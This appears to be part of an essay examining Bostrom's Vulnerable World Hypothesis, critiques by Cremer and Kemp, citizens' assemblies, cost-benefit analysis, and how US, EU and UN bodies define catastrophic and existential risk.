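Most of the argument for surveillance in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" does not depend on longtermism. Someone who gave no weight to future generations could still follow Bostrom from the danger of new inventions to the "freedom tag", a surveillance device that everyone would wear. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza, but it is far short of extinction. He deliberately set the threshold this low because even people who distrust surveillance might accept it to prevent a disaster of that size.

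Bostrom does rely on longtermism when he rejects a complete halt to technology, because he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp call this a trap, because people must either develop technologies so dangerous that everyone needs watching, or stop and suffer what Bostrom defines as an existential catastrophe. Without that definition, a halt would be an enormous sacrifice that some people might still prefer to the freedom tag. But his practical objection would remain, since stopping all invention would require something close to worldwide control of research.

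In other respects Cremer and Kemp's reading is harsher than the text supports. They call extreme policing and widespread surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", but he offers no overall verdict. He warns that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, that people might become afraid to say anything unusual, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow an alternative. He would start with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and limiting the supply of synthetic DNA to a few closely monitored suppliers. Cremer and Kemp also suggest that he dismisses giving up certain technologies, but he calls only giving up all of them "hardly realistic".

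They have a better case against Bostrom's presentation. In a box for policymakers at the front of the paper, he writes that a general defence against such inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world, which in some scenarios must be in place before the technology exists. He deliberately says little about the drawbacks because he thinks people already know them. He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could impose the protection on everyone else, and that the means need not be fully legitimate. In 2002 he had defended pre-emptive force against a country that insisted on developing something like nanobots able to destroy the biosphere. An aspiring autocrat could easily quote the box and leave out the caveats.

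It is also unclear whether the system would work. Cremer and Kemp find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, though freedom tags would reveal far more than phone records do. Their more serious objection is that the organisations most likely to create a catastrophic technology are armed forces, huge technology firms and powerful states, which are often the same ones that would run the surveillance. Monitoring citizens would not stop a government's own weapons laboratory. Bostrom accepts part of this, and thinks stronger control at home could make wars between states more likely. The economist Robin Hanson, an early critic, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance (*Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson 2018).

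### Would citizens choose better?

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to submit policies for reducing existential risk to deliberative assemblies, and then to a wider group of ordinary citizens for approval. In a typical citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot, and the members hear from experts, discuss the question and vote on recommendations. Cremer and Kemp's reasons are that the future of the species belongs to everyone, that varied groups make better judgements, and that voters can block a terrible idea before anyone acts on it.

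The evidence for better judgement starts with a mathematical model and computer simulations by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which show that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a more uniform group of individually better ones. Landemore builds on this to argue that inclusive democracies should, on average, make better decisions than a few wise people. But Hong and Page assume that the problem-solvers all agree on what counts as a better answer. That assumption fits a group estimating the chance of a pandemic much better than one arguing about whether it is a loss if happy people never exist.

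The track record of democracies is more direct evidence. Democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and they make war less likely. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping policies, including laws against the destruction of ecosystems, and people often become more concerned and more willing to act after studying a problem. If anything, experts tend to complain that the public is too cautious, for example about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Cremer and Kemp take this as reassurance that voters won't risk global catastrophe, though it is less reassuring if excessive caution delays a vaccine or keeps coal plants running.

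Cremer and Kemp think it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia. They are surely right, so assemblies would be a good safeguard against the worst use of longtermist arithmetic. Assemblies would protect less well when voters fear for their own lives. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, and only one senator voted against it. Bostrom expects that if terrorists had destroyed a few great cities with homemade bombs, the public would probably strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Cremer and Kemp answer that disaster research has shown mass panic to be a myth, and that elites are the ones who panic. But findings about disasters such as floods may not apply to terrorism, where there are suspects to lock up.

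### What longtermists can say in reply

Many longtermists accept moral limits on what anyone may do for the future. Greaves and MacAskill's argument, for instance, allows strict prohibitions. In *The Precipice*, Ord tells readers who want to reduce existential risk not to act unilaterally or without integrity. Shulman and Thornley would keep the longtermist argument out of government policy altogether. Critics therefore can't attribute the worst conclusions to longtermists in general. But these commitments don't make the argument safe for others to use, because the prohibitions aren't part of the calculation. An official could drop them, keep the 10¹⁶ future lives, and still multiply correctly.

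Longtermists also have a special reason to fear tyranny, since they count a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Suppose freedom tags would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction but add a 2-in-1,000 chance of a dictatorship that never ended. A longtermist who thought the two outcomes about equally bad would reject the tags. An analyst who counted only people alive today would consider just the few decades of dictatorship those people would live through, and might well accept the tags. This is an advantage of the longtermist framing, but it depends on an honest estimate of the risk of dictatorship, and the people who would control the tags have a motive to put that risk at zero.

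Governments have expanded their emergency powers without appealing to astronomical numbers of future people. They did so after the September 11 attacks, which killed about 3,000 people, and American presidents acquired sole control of nuclear weapons half a century before Bostrom wrote about existential risk. The evidence that Cremer and Kemp collect therefore shows that frightened governments seize power, but not that longtermism makes them worse. It still might, because wars end, while a threat to every future generation could justify special powers for as long as any risk remains.

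Democracy has a weakness too, because people not yet born can't vote. Voters have good reason to oppose disasters that could kill them, as Cremer and Kemp argue, but that reason doesn't cover harms that begin after they die. Even for dangers in their own lifetimes, the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed ranked extinction below most other issues. Governments can appoint someone to represent future people without letting that person overrule the living. Wales, for example, has a commissioner for future generations, who can advise and criticise public bodies but can't force them to change course.

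### Cost-benefit analysis in the same hands

Officials could misuse cost-benefit analysis too. It bases the value of a life on what people will pay for safety, and poorer people pay less because they have less. American agencies avoid valuing poorer Americans' lives less by using one average figure for everybody, but the figures can still differ between countries. If an analyst values a life at $10 million in a rich country and $1 million in a poor one, moving a dangerous laboratory to the poor country looks like a benefit, even if the laboratory would kill just as many people there.

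National agencies also usually count only their own residents. An analysis of extinction that counts only Americans leaves out about 24 of every 25 deaths, so it supports too little protection. It could also make a drastic response look better than it is. For example, a pre-emptive strike that would kill a million foreigners and save 10,000 Americans in expectation would count as a benefit.

Experts run these calculations, and few citizens could check them. Voters don't choose the discount rate, yet changing it from 7% to 3% raised the calculated benefit of Shulman and Thornley's programme by almost half. But a critic can at least find the rate, dispute it and redo the calculation.

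The freedom tag is a good test of how much protection the method gives. At Bostrom's price, tags for 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. For a disaster that would kill 15% of humanity, with each life valued at only $1 million, the tags would be worth buying if they cut the chance of the disaster by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This calculation counts no future people. It favors the tags mainly because it leaves out privacy and freedom. If people would pay an average of $1,000 a year not to wear the tag, the required cut rises to about 0.8 points, but the analyst has to think to include that amount.

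The two framings give different answers when the probability is tiny. Suppose the tags would cut the annual chance of extinction by one in a billion. If we count only people alive today, that saves eight lives a year in expectation, and no cost-benefit analyst would spend $1.1 trillion on it. If we count 10¹⁶ future lives, it saves 10 million, and the tags seem well worth the money. Cost-benefit analysis is therefore safer when the threat is speculative, and speculative threats are the easiest for a leader to invent. When a threat is both enormous and likely, it gives people hardly more protection than longtermism does, and they would have to rely on courts, constitutional rights and laws that actually expire.

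### What governments actually use

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in 2022, uses the vocabulary of existential risk studies but not the field's best-known definition of existential risk. Under the U.S. Code, an "existential risk" is one that could end in human extinction. This definition doesn't mention the loss of humanity's potential, so a permanent dictatorship wouldn't count. A global catastrophic risk is one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no minimum number of deaths.

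The Act requires a report to Congress every ten years. The report must list the threats, including very unlikely ones, and give expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a period well within the lifetimes of most people now alive. Officials must also prepare a strategy for meeting the basic needs of American civilians in a catastrophe. These definitions and reporting duties give no extra weight to people who might live in later centuries.

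The Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, asked a research centre run by the RAND Corporation to carry out the first assessment, which covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) discuss the far future openly. They set out the utilitarian case, on which perhaps 80 trillion more people could live, and then objections to it, including the political scientist Joseph Nye's complaint that it would create a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". They take neither side and look for what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same policy for different moral reasons. Their example is building resilient communities, which would cope better with both today's disasters and worse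 ones later.

They assess each threat by four kinds of consequence:

- *Mortality* is the rough number of deaths within a few years.
- *Ecosystem instability* is disruption to the natural systems that people depend on.
- *Societal instability* is disruption to the economy and government.
- *Reduced human capability* is damage to other parts of a good life, such as health and control over one's surroundings.

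A disaster could therefore count as catastrophic because it destroyed governments, even if it killed relatively few people. An assessor could also record the harm done by a surveillance state, which a count of deaths would miss. The highest level on the mortality scale is "billions or more", so a war that killed 5 billion people and one that killed everybody would get the same rating. Willis and colleagues list extinction separately, as the one outcome from which recovery is impossible, but they never weight it by the number of people who might have lived afterwards.

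They also differ from Posner and from Shulman and Thornley in that they put no price on the lives at stake and decline to make probabilities central, because the evidence for many of the threats is so thin. They can say that a supereruption happens roughly once every 15,000 years, but published estimates for nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%, and they call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

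Their advice is to plan where the evidence is adequate, fund research where it isn't, and adapt to whatever uncertainty remains. A government that followed it would have less excuse for drastic action against an imagined threat. But the evidence is weakest for AI and engineered pandemics, which Ord considers the two largest risks, so officials who waited for good evidence might start planning too late.

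Ordinary national risk assessment is narrower still. FEMA's regular review of the worst threats to the United States uses thresholds for deaths, economic damage and psychological harm, all within the country. Recent AI rules also focus on harm to people alive now, so regulators can enforce them without taking a view on the distant future. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The lowest threshold for a global catastrophe that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites is 10 million deaths, 200,000 times as many. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, calls for developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model, along with the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

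The United Nations comes closer to the longtermist definition. Willis and colleagues quote an account from its Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) that describes existential risks as events "leading to either human extinction or the irreversible end of development". The second half resembles Bostrom's permanent stagnation. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance also funded the literature review and survey for UNDRR's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), which discloses the funding. Even so, a government could treat the end of development as a catastrophe without counting 10¹⁶ future people when it sets a budget.
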